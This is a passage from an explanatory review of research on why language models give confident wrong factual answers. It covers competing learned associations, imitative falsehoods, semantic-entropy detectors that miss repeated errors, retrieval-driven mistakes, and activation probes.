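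The idea builds on *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 similar questions. Each question gives a description that fits two scientists and a fact that rules out one of them, and the model has to choose between them. Two further questions test the model on the deciding facts separately. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the wrong scientist on 2.5–37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and how much thinking it did. In 36–80% of these errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

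When Hu and colleagues put the profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the worst erred on 3.4% of questions. The models could therefore compare the profiles, but had difficulty recalling the right facts from their weights and applying them to the choice. More thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. Two correct answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than six out of six, so luck may account for some of the errors that seem to occur despite knowledge.

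Tong and colleagues call an association that leads to an answer a "latent key", since nobody observes it directly. Let k_r be the key that leads to the right answer y_r, k_w the key that leads to the wrong answer y_w, and x the question. The model's odds of giving the right answer are then

P(y_r | x) / P(y_w | x) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)].

The first factor compares how common the two associations were in the training text, and the second compares how closely the question's words go with each. Suppose the wrong association was three times as common and the question's words go with it twice as closely. The factors are then 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 6 for the right answer, or a probability of about 14%, if nothing else matters. If the question's words instead go with the right association six times as closely, the odds become 2 to 1 and the right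 answer gets 67%, even though the wrong association is still three times as common.

This equation takes its general form from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The rest assumes that only two associations matter, that each reliably leads to its own answer, and that the text around the question favours neither. It also assumes that the model's links between words and associations reflect how often the two occurred together in training. Hu and colleagues couldn't check this last assumption for the commercial models because they had no access to the training text.

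The results are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, in which models just pick the more famous person. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with more thinking had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. If frequency matters, it is probably the frequency of a particular link, such as the one between a scientist and an award, rather than that of the name.

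### Removing words and adding training

Tong and colleagues tested the account on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,066 ScientistQA questions for which the model passed the separate fact checks. They took a keyword in each question, such as an award or a university, and replaced the numbers that represent it with an average over the whole vocabulary. This removes the word's meaning but leaves the rest of the question unchanged. They then measured how far the model's preference between the two names shifted, using the difference in log-probability per token.

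When the model had answered wrongly, removing a keyword shifted the preference by 0.45 on average, while removing unrelated words of the same length shifted it by 0.04. When the model had answered correctly, the shifts were 0.50 and almost zero. Right answers depended on single keywords at least as much as wrong ones did, so strong dependence on a keyword isn't a sign of error.

In a second test, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, having the model describe each scientist 20 times and counting how often the keyword came up. For questions the model had answered wrongly, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the scientist it belonged to and 8% of descriptions of the other. For questions it had answered correctly, the shares were 39% and 7%. Tong and colleagues see these gaps as evidence of strong links between names and keywords. But they chose keywords that distinguish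 one scientist's profile from the other's, so the test also shows that the model can match awards to their winners. It provides less direct evidence about a clue that fits both candidates, such as Warner Bros. Records.

Right and wrong answers differed more clearly in how the keywords combined. Two keywords compete if one pushes the model towards the right name and the other towards the wrong one. This happened in 19.3% of keyword pairs in wrongly answered questions and 13.7% in correctly answered ones. The gap is modest, but an experiment supports the link between competing keywords and errors. Tong and colleagues selected 91 wrongly answered questions with strongly competing keywords and sampled ten new answers to each. The right name appeared in 38% of the samples. Removing the misleading keyword raised the share to 52%, removing the helpful one lowered it to 15%, and removing random words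 instead of the misleading keyword left it at 38%. Competing keywords therefore affect what the model writes, although these errors were far from consistent, since the model gave the right name in more than a third of its samples before any words were removed.

None of these tests shows where the associations come from. To find out, Tong and colleagues gave three small models extra training on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. In the most uneven version, one person in each pair appeared with one institution in 28 sentences and with a second institution in two, while the other person had the reverse pattern. In the balanced version, every link between a person and an institution appeared in two sentences, and neutral facts filled the rest.

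The models then read biographies of both people and had to choose between them. Both biographies in a prompt mentioned the same institution, so it gave no reason to prefer either person. The models still leaned towards the person they had seen more often with that institution. The researchers measured this preference by comparing prompts that mentioned one institution with prompts that mentioned the other. As the training became more uneven, the difference in preference grew from 0.03 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.002 to 0.06 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral-3-3B. It grew in all nine training runs.

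Because only the training mix changed, the experiment shows that exposure can cause such a preference, but not how many errors in ordinary use have this cause. The researchers trained only the last four blocks of layers and a final normalisation layer, and measured shifts in preference, not the number of wrong answers. The effect was also about nine times as large in Ministral as in Llama.

### A detector based on removing keywords

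Right answers also depend on strong associations, so Tong and colleagues built a detector based on what happens when the strongest one is removed. In one question, Llama wrongly ranked Peter Higgs above Stephen Hawking by 0.67. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", it ranked Hawking higher by 0.33. In another, it correctly ranked Shinya Yamanaka first by 1.63, and removing a mention of the Canada Gairdner award cut that lead to 0.01 but didn't reverse it. Removing the key phrase can thus switch the model from a wrong answer to the right one, but if the model was already right, it tends to leave the two answers nearly tied.

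The detector splits the question into two-word pieces, neutralises each in turn, and records how this changes the model's preference for its own answer over a rival. It then deletes the most influential piece and repeats the process on what is left. A classifier trained on answers marked as right or wrong combines these changes with the model's activations. On the ScientistQA questions where Llama knew the deciding facts, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.910, while semantic entropy reached 0.518, barely better than guessing.

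The detector's score of 0.910 was measured under favourable conditions. On the same kind of question, it scored 0.861 for a Qwen model and 0.822 for a Mistral model. Its score for Llama fell to 0.794 on the full ScientistQA set, which includes questions for which Llama lacked the facts. It was only about 0.75 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where an error may build up over several steps instead of coming from one misleading phrase.

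It is also unclear how much of the score depends on removing keywords. A classifier that used Llama's activations without removal reached 0.894, and a version of the full detector that removed random pieces of text reached 0.889. Removal made more difference for Qwen, where it raised the activation-based score from 0.762 to 0.853. It also helped more when Tong and colleagues trained the detector on scientists and applied it to athletes, musicians and buildings, raising the score from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. The results on new subjects therefore support the theory of competing associations more strongly than the high score on ScientistQA does.

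The detector also needs a rival answer. ScientistQA supplies one in every question, but a user who asks an open question usually has none. In a separate test without the rival answer, the AUROC fell from 0.902 to 0.866 for Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 for Qwen. Where reliable profiles of the two scientists are available, checking the answer against them works better. A fact-checking model that compared both names with the profiles scored 0.926 on the questions whose facts Llama knew, and 0.987 on the full set.

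### Falsehoods learned from text

Competing associations can lead a model to a wrong answer even if it has learned only true facts. A model can also repeat a falsehood in sample after sample because many pages in its training text contained the same false claim.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2021 to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false claims that models pick up from human writing. Its 817 questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and superstition. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. The question has no objective answer, but models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data.

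Recent models do much better on these questions. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) tested seven models on a revised version with 790 questions, each offering one true and one false answer. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true answer 97.9% of the time, GPT-5 97.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 97.3%. DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest, at 84.7%. These scores don't show that the models have stopped repeating common falsehoods, because guessing would score 50%, the prompt told the models to answer truthfully and scientifically, and recognising a true answer is easier than producing one. The questions have also been public for years, so the answers may have been in the training data.

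When Nery and colleagues translated the questions into Filipino, GPT-5 scored 97.7% again, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.7% to 68.5% and DeepSeek-V3 from 84.7% to 57.2%. If a model rejects a myth in English and accepts it in Filipino, it has made an error despite knowledge, unless it misunderstood the translation. A model may therefore have learned both the myth and the truth, and the language of the question may affect which one it gives.

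Models also seem to handle famous myths better than less familiar ones. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and language models on 28 items about autism. The models endorsed myths more often than the people did, and Gemini had the highest error rate, at 48.7%. But the models did better than people on some widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism. One explanation is that people write many corrections of popular myths, and these corrections also become training text. A benchmark of well-known misconceptions may therefore underestimate how often models repeat obscure ones.

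### Four regimes of error

Tong and colleagues separate these causes by sorting errors into four regimes. In *knowledge deficit*, the model has no clear answer even when it follows the right association. In *wrong knowledge*, the model clearly favours a wrong answer. In *context distraction*, the model could answer correctly, but something in the prompt makes a competing association stronger. In *unstable inference*, several associations are about equally strong, so the answer changes from sample to sample.

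Tong and colleagues assign the labels after the model has answered wrongly, using the reference answer and two tests. The first test estimates how strongly the model favours the right answer without the distracting context. For ScientistQA, they ask yes-or-no questions about the deciding facts. For TriviaQA, whose original prompts included a retrieved passage, they ask the question without the passage. For the second test, they sample six new answers to the original prompt and count the wrong ones.

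| Regime | Preference for the right answer in the first test | Wrong answers in six samples | Share of ScientistQA errors | Share of TriviaQA errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Below 0.25 | Any number | 5% | 48% |
| Knowledge deficit | 0.25 to 0.75 | Any number | 43% | 37% |
| Context distraction | Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | 15% | 2% |

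The remaining 1–2% of errors fit none of the regimes. In this terminology, context distraction is close to a repeated error despite knowledge, and unstable inference is close to a varying error despite knowledge. The other two regimes more loosely resemble confident and uncertain knowledge gaps. A score below 0.25 on TriviaQA shows that the model favors a particular wrong answer over the right one, but not that it was trained on a false statement, since a strong association could produce the same preference.

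The labels also depend on the tests. In an earlier check, the model had seemed to know the deciding facts for some ScientistQA questions. Of its errors on those questions, 57% were labeled context distraction, but 15% were still labeled knowledge deficits because the new test gave a less clear result. Tong and colleagues describe the labels as retrospective and don't claim that the labels identify the true cause of any single error. They also warn against comparing the percentages across datasets, since each dataset has its own version of the first test.

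Tong and colleagues expect keyword removal to work best for context distraction, outside evidence to work best for wrong knowledge, and measures of disagreement between samples to help with knowledge deficits and unstable inference. The last two regimes make up 58% of the errors on the full ScientistQA set, yet semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.528 on that set, and SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares samples, reached 0.580. A likely reason is that the knowledge-deficit label does not depend on the six new samples, so it can apply even when a model with no clear knowledge of either scientist chooses the same wrong name every time.

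## Detectors that ask the model again and compare the answers

Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a warning, so it can find an error only if the answers vary. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often a model's errors vary rather than repeat. This is why it barely did better than guessing at finding Llama's errors on the full set of ScientistQA questions, but is one of the stronger detectors on other questions.

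### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues present the best-known version, which builds on an earlier paper from the same Oxford group. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1, which lets the answers differ.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group.
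3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread across them.
4. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the detector flags the answer.

In the simplest version, the entropy depends only on how many answers fall in each group:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all mean different things. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave to their tokens. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well, so the method also works for models whose developers hide these probabilities.

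Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Edda Marlow, the invented composer from Selkirk, was born. It answers "Selkirk" six times, "Edinburgh" three times and "Galashiels" once. The entropy is

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

The table compares this with three other cases, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Ten sampled answers | Most common answer | Entropy | Result |
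|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's birthplace: Honolulu 10 | Right | 0 | Passes |
| Obama's birthplace: Chicago 10 | Wrong | 0 | Passes (missed error) |
| Marlow's birthplace: Selkirk 6, Edinburgh 3, Galashiels 1 | Right | 0.90 | Flagged (false alarm) |
| Marlow's birthplace: Edinburgh 6, Selkirk 3, Galashiels 1 | Wrong | 0.90 | Flagged |

The formula uses the sizes of the groups, not which group is right. Swapping Selkirk and Edinburgh makes the most common answer wrong without changing the score. So even when the detector groups the answers perfectly, it passes repeated errors and flags a correct answer if the model also gives enough scattered alternatives. A different threshold can't solve the Chicago case, because no answer scores below 0.

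Poor grouping causes further mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the detector flagged a correct answer. Grouping can also hide a real disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by Oxford's OATML group, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The system put "brain" and "central nervous system" in the same group, although the difference matters for that question.

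### What the average score includes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and maths word problems. Each model also gave one answer at a low temperature, and the researchers measured how well the entropy of the ten samples predicted whether this answer was wrong. The AUROC averaged 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.69 for a trained classifier and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

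The 0.79 covers every wrong answer, including repeated errors, which the method isn't designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call it a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, their word for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024).

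A detector could average 0.79 by being fairly good at finding all errors, or by being excellent at finding errors that change when the model is asked again and useless at finding errors that repeat. Only separate scores for the two kinds of error can show which.

### Repeated and varying errors scored separately

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for four models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two of them, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, write one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA; PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying fame; and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

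Darshan and colleagues asked each model every question three times and counted an error if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. They called the error a "ghost" if at least two of the wrong answers matched, and "flickering" if all three differed. In one ghost, LLaDA answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when his sport is football. In one flickering error, it gave the composer of "The Mission" as "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", when the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

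Ghosts are roughly the errors that repeat, and flickering errors are roughly the ones that vary, but two matching answers out of three is a lenient test of repetition. Some ghosts are abstentions. For example, when asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there were several cathedrals and that it couldn't determine the answer.

The detector in this test measured the share of answer pairs that disagree, which is a simpler measure related to semantic entropy. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.80–0.96 for errors that varied between answers but only 0.34–0.55 for errors that were repeated.

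An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to get higher suspicion scores than errors. For example, if all three answers agree for every repeated error and for 68% of the correctly answered questions, each error ties with 68% of the correct answers and scores lower than the other 32%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.34. The labelling rule probably contributes to such low values. It counts a question as correctly answered if at least one of its three answers is right, so the "correct" group includes questions on which the model's answers disagreed.

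Reversing the score, so that agreement indicates a likely error, wouldn't solve the problem. For Dream on HotpotQA, it would raise the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.34 to 0.66 but lower it for varying errors from 0.80 to 0.20.

The overall AUROC is an average of the two separate values, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If r is the share of errors that repeat, then

overall AUROC = r × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − r) × AUROC(varying).

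On TriviaQA, 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated, compared with 30% of Dream's. The overall values are

LLaDA: 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96 = 0.61

Dream: 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.77.

The detector appears to work much better on Dream only because Dream made fewer repeated errors. It was no better at finding Dream's repeated errors and was worse at finding its varying ones.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar gap for semantic entropy itself, using a stricter definition of repetition. The researchers sampled 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as repeated only if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. For four models on two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.36–0.54 on repeated errors and 0.82–0.92 on varying ones. Among models ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made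 far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that pattern continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and comparing samples will detect a shrinking share.

### How much of the gap is circular

Both studies use agreement first to sort the errors and then to detect them, which makes part of the gap inevitable. With three samples, an error counts as varying only if all the answers differ, which also gives it the highest possible disagreement score. It can tie with a correct answer's score but never fall below it. Darshan and colleagues found correlations of −0.94 to −1.00 between the measure used to sort the errors and the score used to detect them. They therefore treat the raw gap as a description of how the detector behaves, not as independent evidence that repeated errors are harder to find.

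To get such evidence, the researchers kept the same two groups of errors and changed the detector. One replacement measured how many words the full responses shared, and another used numerical representations of the text to measure how close the responses were in meaning. The third was a classifier that used only one response at a time. Diffusion models fill in their blanks gradually, so the researchers could train the classifier on when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was at that point.

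| Basis of the detector | AUROC for repeated errors | AUROC for varying errors | Gap within each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between extracted answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Shared words in full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Closeness in meaning of full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |
| How a single response took shape (diffusion models only) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 | 0.04–0.16 |

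The gap shrank but stayed positive in every test. For the two measures that compare full responses, all the confidence intervals excluded zero, but these measures are only partly independent because they use the same three responses used to sort the errors. The single-response classifier is a cleaner test. Its gap was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA but only on PopQA for Dream.

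In another check, Darshan and colleagues sampled 18 responses from LLaDA to each of 150 questions. They used nine responses per question to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The gap remained clear on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly vanished on PopQA, at 0.07 for shared words and 0.02 for closeness in meaning. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. Detectors that use other information can find some of them.

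The share of errors that repeat is less certain than the gap. Darshan and colleagues first matched answers by shared words. When they instead required each answer to entail the other, as Farquhar and colleagues do, 15–47% of the errors changed groups, and the share of LLaDA's errors on PopQA that repeated fell from 65% to 20%. A figure for how common repeated errors are is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to match answers.

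### Agreement and token probability as separate signals

A model can seem certain by one measure and uncertain by another. *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses only repeated answers to sort errors into "overconfident" and "unaware" ones. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) adds the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives four kinds of error: Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted. Chauhan then predicts which kinds can be found by comparing samples, which by using token probabilities, and which by asking a language model to judge the answer.

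| | Wrong answers vary | Wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | *Drift*: comparing samples or a judge can find it | *Entrenched*: only a judge can find it |
| **Low token probability** | *Confabulation*: all three can find it | *Knotted*: token probabilities or a judge can find it |

Drift can occur when a model is uncertain only about the first token of a name and nearly certain about the rest once that token is chosen. The average token probability is then high, even though the next sample may begin with a different token and the model can't give a high probability to several different complete answers at once. A Knotted error can arise when a model always gives the same answer but spreads its probability over many wordings.

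*DECK* sorts answers by the signals that detectors use, not by what the model knows, so an Entrenched error may be a knowledge gap or an error despite knowledge. On PopQA questions about little-known subjects, 38–50% of the answers fell in the Confabulation cell, as Chauhan had predicted. But about 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in the Entrenched cell. Chauhan's explanation is that a model with no information about a person's occupation may keep giving the same common answer, such as "politician". These percentages seem to cover right answers as well as wrong ones, so some of the answers counted as Entrenched may be correct.

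Chauhan also compared the best detector of each type on the same questions. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the detector that compares samples reached an AUROC of 0.81, the one that uses token probabilities 0.79 and the judge 0.84. For the stronger GPT-4o and Gemini, all three types fell to 0.63–0.68. Chauhan attributes the fall to a shift towards Entrenched errors, which would fit Tan and colleagues' results on model size. But judges scored lower too, so the remaining errors may also have been harder for other models to recognise.

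The detectors did worst on SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer. The three models confidently invented an answer 88–93% of the time, and no type of detector scored above 0.59. A judge has no correct answer to compare with, and comparing a model's answers finds no disagreement when it repeats the same invented one. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before the model answers them, because the right response is to abstain.

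Token probabilities can still help when the samples agree. *DECK*'s Knotted errors show why, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) provides evidence from seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all samples fell into one meaning group for 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions, so their semantic entropy was zero. On six of the seven datasets, the typical error of this kind had less certain token probabilities than the typical correct answer. However, between 21% and 56% of these errors looked more certain than the median correct answer.

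### Agreement when the system looks things up

Repeated errors also occur with retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model along with the question. If the search returns the same misleading material each time, repeated sampling produces the same wrong answer. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a model asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours. The answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning material linked to Ramesses II, and the model named Ramesses II in all five samples.

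Julka tested GPT-4o-mini with two retrieval systems on medical questions and questions that combine several facts. One system searched for relevant passages, and the other also used a graph of links between people, places and other entities. The model answered each question five times, and all five answers agreed for 59% of the errors with passage search and 42% with graph search. A detector that only compares the answers cannot detect those errors. With graph search, the share was 8% on one medical dataset and 67% on another that asked for yes, no or maybe, which leaves few ways to disagree.

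Julka then checked the evidence behind the answers. Of the 141 errors without disagreement under graph search, 134 triggered at least one of two warnings: the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, or the graph gave it little or no support. But many correct answers triggered the graph warning too. On one dataset, 104 of the 144 answers in the graph score's highest-risk band were right. Julka also tested a rule that accepted an answer only if the samples, the passages and the graph all looked safe. It accepted 8% of answers, and 92% of those were right, compared with 70% of all answers.

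### More samples, new wordings and a second model

More samples give a better estimate of how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats, but five samples all agree 59% of the time, which produces an estimate of 0. With 20 samples, this happens only 12% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the count-based version of semantic entropy is usually too low at ordinary sample sizes.

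More samples give a better estimate of disagreement, but they don't show which answer is right. If an answer has a probability of 0.9, drawing more samples makes a different answer more likely to appear, which helps expose an error if the first answer is wrong but can cause a false alarm if it is right. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, 20 samples will still all agree on it 82% of the time.

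The experiments suggest that the gain from extra samples is limited. Julka took 20 samples per question on 100 questions that require several facts, using passage search, and 68% of the errors still showed no disagreement. With five samples on a larger set of the same kind, the share was 79%. When Darshan and colleagues checked with 18 samples, about 79% of LLaDA's errors kept the label they had received from three. On HotpotQA, the gap between repeated and varying errors hardly changed, from 0.244 to 0.250. Extra samples also require more computing. The Oxford group considers about five sufficient and estimates that semantic entropy, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer.

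Rewording the question is a stronger test because it changes what the model responds to. Kim and colleagues found that for most of the errors they studied, at least one of ten paraphrases led to the correct answer, so the paraphrases must have produced some disagreement. But that disagreement may be too small to trigger a detector. If a model answers one paraphrase correctly and gives the same wrong answer to the other nine, the entropy is 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5 in the worked example. Errors that persist through every wording may produce no disagreement.

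Rewording a question can also change a correct answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers the original question correctly but fails on an equivalent paraphrase. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how prompt changes, such as reordering the options, affect answers to multiple-choice questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed between prompts, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, the models answered 25–30% of the questions correctly but only 15–20% both correctly and consistently. A detector that compares answers across prompts would therefore flag many correct answers as suspect. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mostly detect consistency, not correctness.

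Asking a different model can reveal an error that one model always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Darshan and colleagues found a similar difference between LLaDA and Dream. Asked to name Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Of the 347 questions that both models failed, LLaDA repeated its error on 248, and Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248.

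A second model's answers can provide information that more samples from the first can't, but if the two models disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right. They may also agree on a false answer because both learned it from similar training text.

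## What a model's internal activations reveal

Comparing a model's answers can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. A probe scores the activations that the network computes while producing a single answer, so it could flag a repeated error if those activations differ when the answer is false. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some argue that activations encode whether a statement is true. Others argue that they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which can also happen when the answer is wrong.

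### Training and using a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect a set of answers, often a few thousand, and mark each one right or wrong. They run the text through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer. For a model with about eight billion parameters, this gives roughly 4,000 numbers per answer. The researchers then fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

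P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the answer is wrong.

Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the language model. Afterward, a program reads the same activations while the model writes an ordinary answer, so calculating the score takes very little extra computation. But the program needs access to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

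A simple probe can work very well under controlled conditions. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models of about seven billion parameters on three datasets that pair factual examples with false ones. Logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve other probe designs. The researchers also computed a single direction by subtracting the average activations for factual examples from the average for false ones. Scoring examples only by their position along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. Simhi and colleagues used the same kind of difference between averages to steer models towards right answers.

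Lee and colleagues limit these claims to their paired setting, which removes many of the differences found between texts that a model writes freely. A high score also doesn't prove that the probe detects truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. For example, if most of the wrong answers in the training set are dates and most of the right ones are cities, a probe can score well just by recognising dates. Lee and colleagues ruled out one such shortcut, text length, which on its own predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.61.

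### The case for a truth signal

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on language model activations for true and false statements, and called their paper "The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying". *Not One Belief* describes similar results from Marks and Tegmark, who found a linear pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and from Burns and colleagues, who extracted information about whether statements are true without labelled examples.

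"LLMs Know More Than They Show" (Orgad et al., 2024) makes the stronger claim that a model's activations may encode the right answer while the model writes a wrong one. If so, a good enough probe could use that information to catch confident errors. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal of truthfulness is concentrated in the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Chicago" in a longer sentence, but their probes transferred poorly to new datasets.

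The three example sentences about Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston illustrate the disagreement. The sentence saying that Obama taught law in Chicago is true, while the ones saying that he was born there and that Johnston was born in Portland are false. If activations encode truth, a probe should separate the true sentence from the two false ones. If activations mainly reflect recall, the probe should separate the Johnston sentence from the two about Obama.

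Lists of plain true and false statements can't show whether a probe tracks truth, because true statements also tend to be more familiar and more likely as text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe on such statements and presented new ones in a chat format. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, but the paper cautions that it may track coherence or likelihood instead.

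### Sorting errors by blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues designed a test to separate recall from truth. They took 12,293 prompts about people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, in a form such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each prompt once using greedy decoding.

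For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the last token of the prompt, then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap.

Suppose blocking "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1. If all other cities count as one outcome, the divergence is 0.37, so the answer depended heavily on the name. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" only from 0.15 to 0.12, the divergence is about 0.001, because the model would have predicted much the same cities for almost anyone.

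Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for right answers as the cutoff. They called a wrong answer above it an "associated hallucination" (an association-driven error) and any other wrong answer an "unassociated hallucination" (an unassociated error).

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Association-driven errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

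Association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The cutoff is fairly strict, since an error counts as association-driven only if it depends on the name more than the average right answer does. A lower cutoff would move some of the unassociated errors into this group.

Inside the network, association-driven errors looked much like right answers. In Llama, the activations for the person's name were about as large for association-driven errors as for right answers, but around 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the last-token activations for right answers and association-driven errors varied widely from person to person, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated errors. One reading is that the model handles many unfamiliar names in much the same way because it has little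 specific information about any of them.

Association-driven errors also make up a larger share of the errors about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the names into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. For the least viewed group, Llama answered 5% of prompts correctly, made association-driven errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. For the most viewed group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Association-driven errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors in the least viewed group to 29% in the most viewed. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors could be much more common in everyday use than the overall figure of 16%.

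### What the probes could separate

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. They trained the three probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated the process with five random selections. The table shows the AUROC for Llama.

| Information used by the detector | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
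|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
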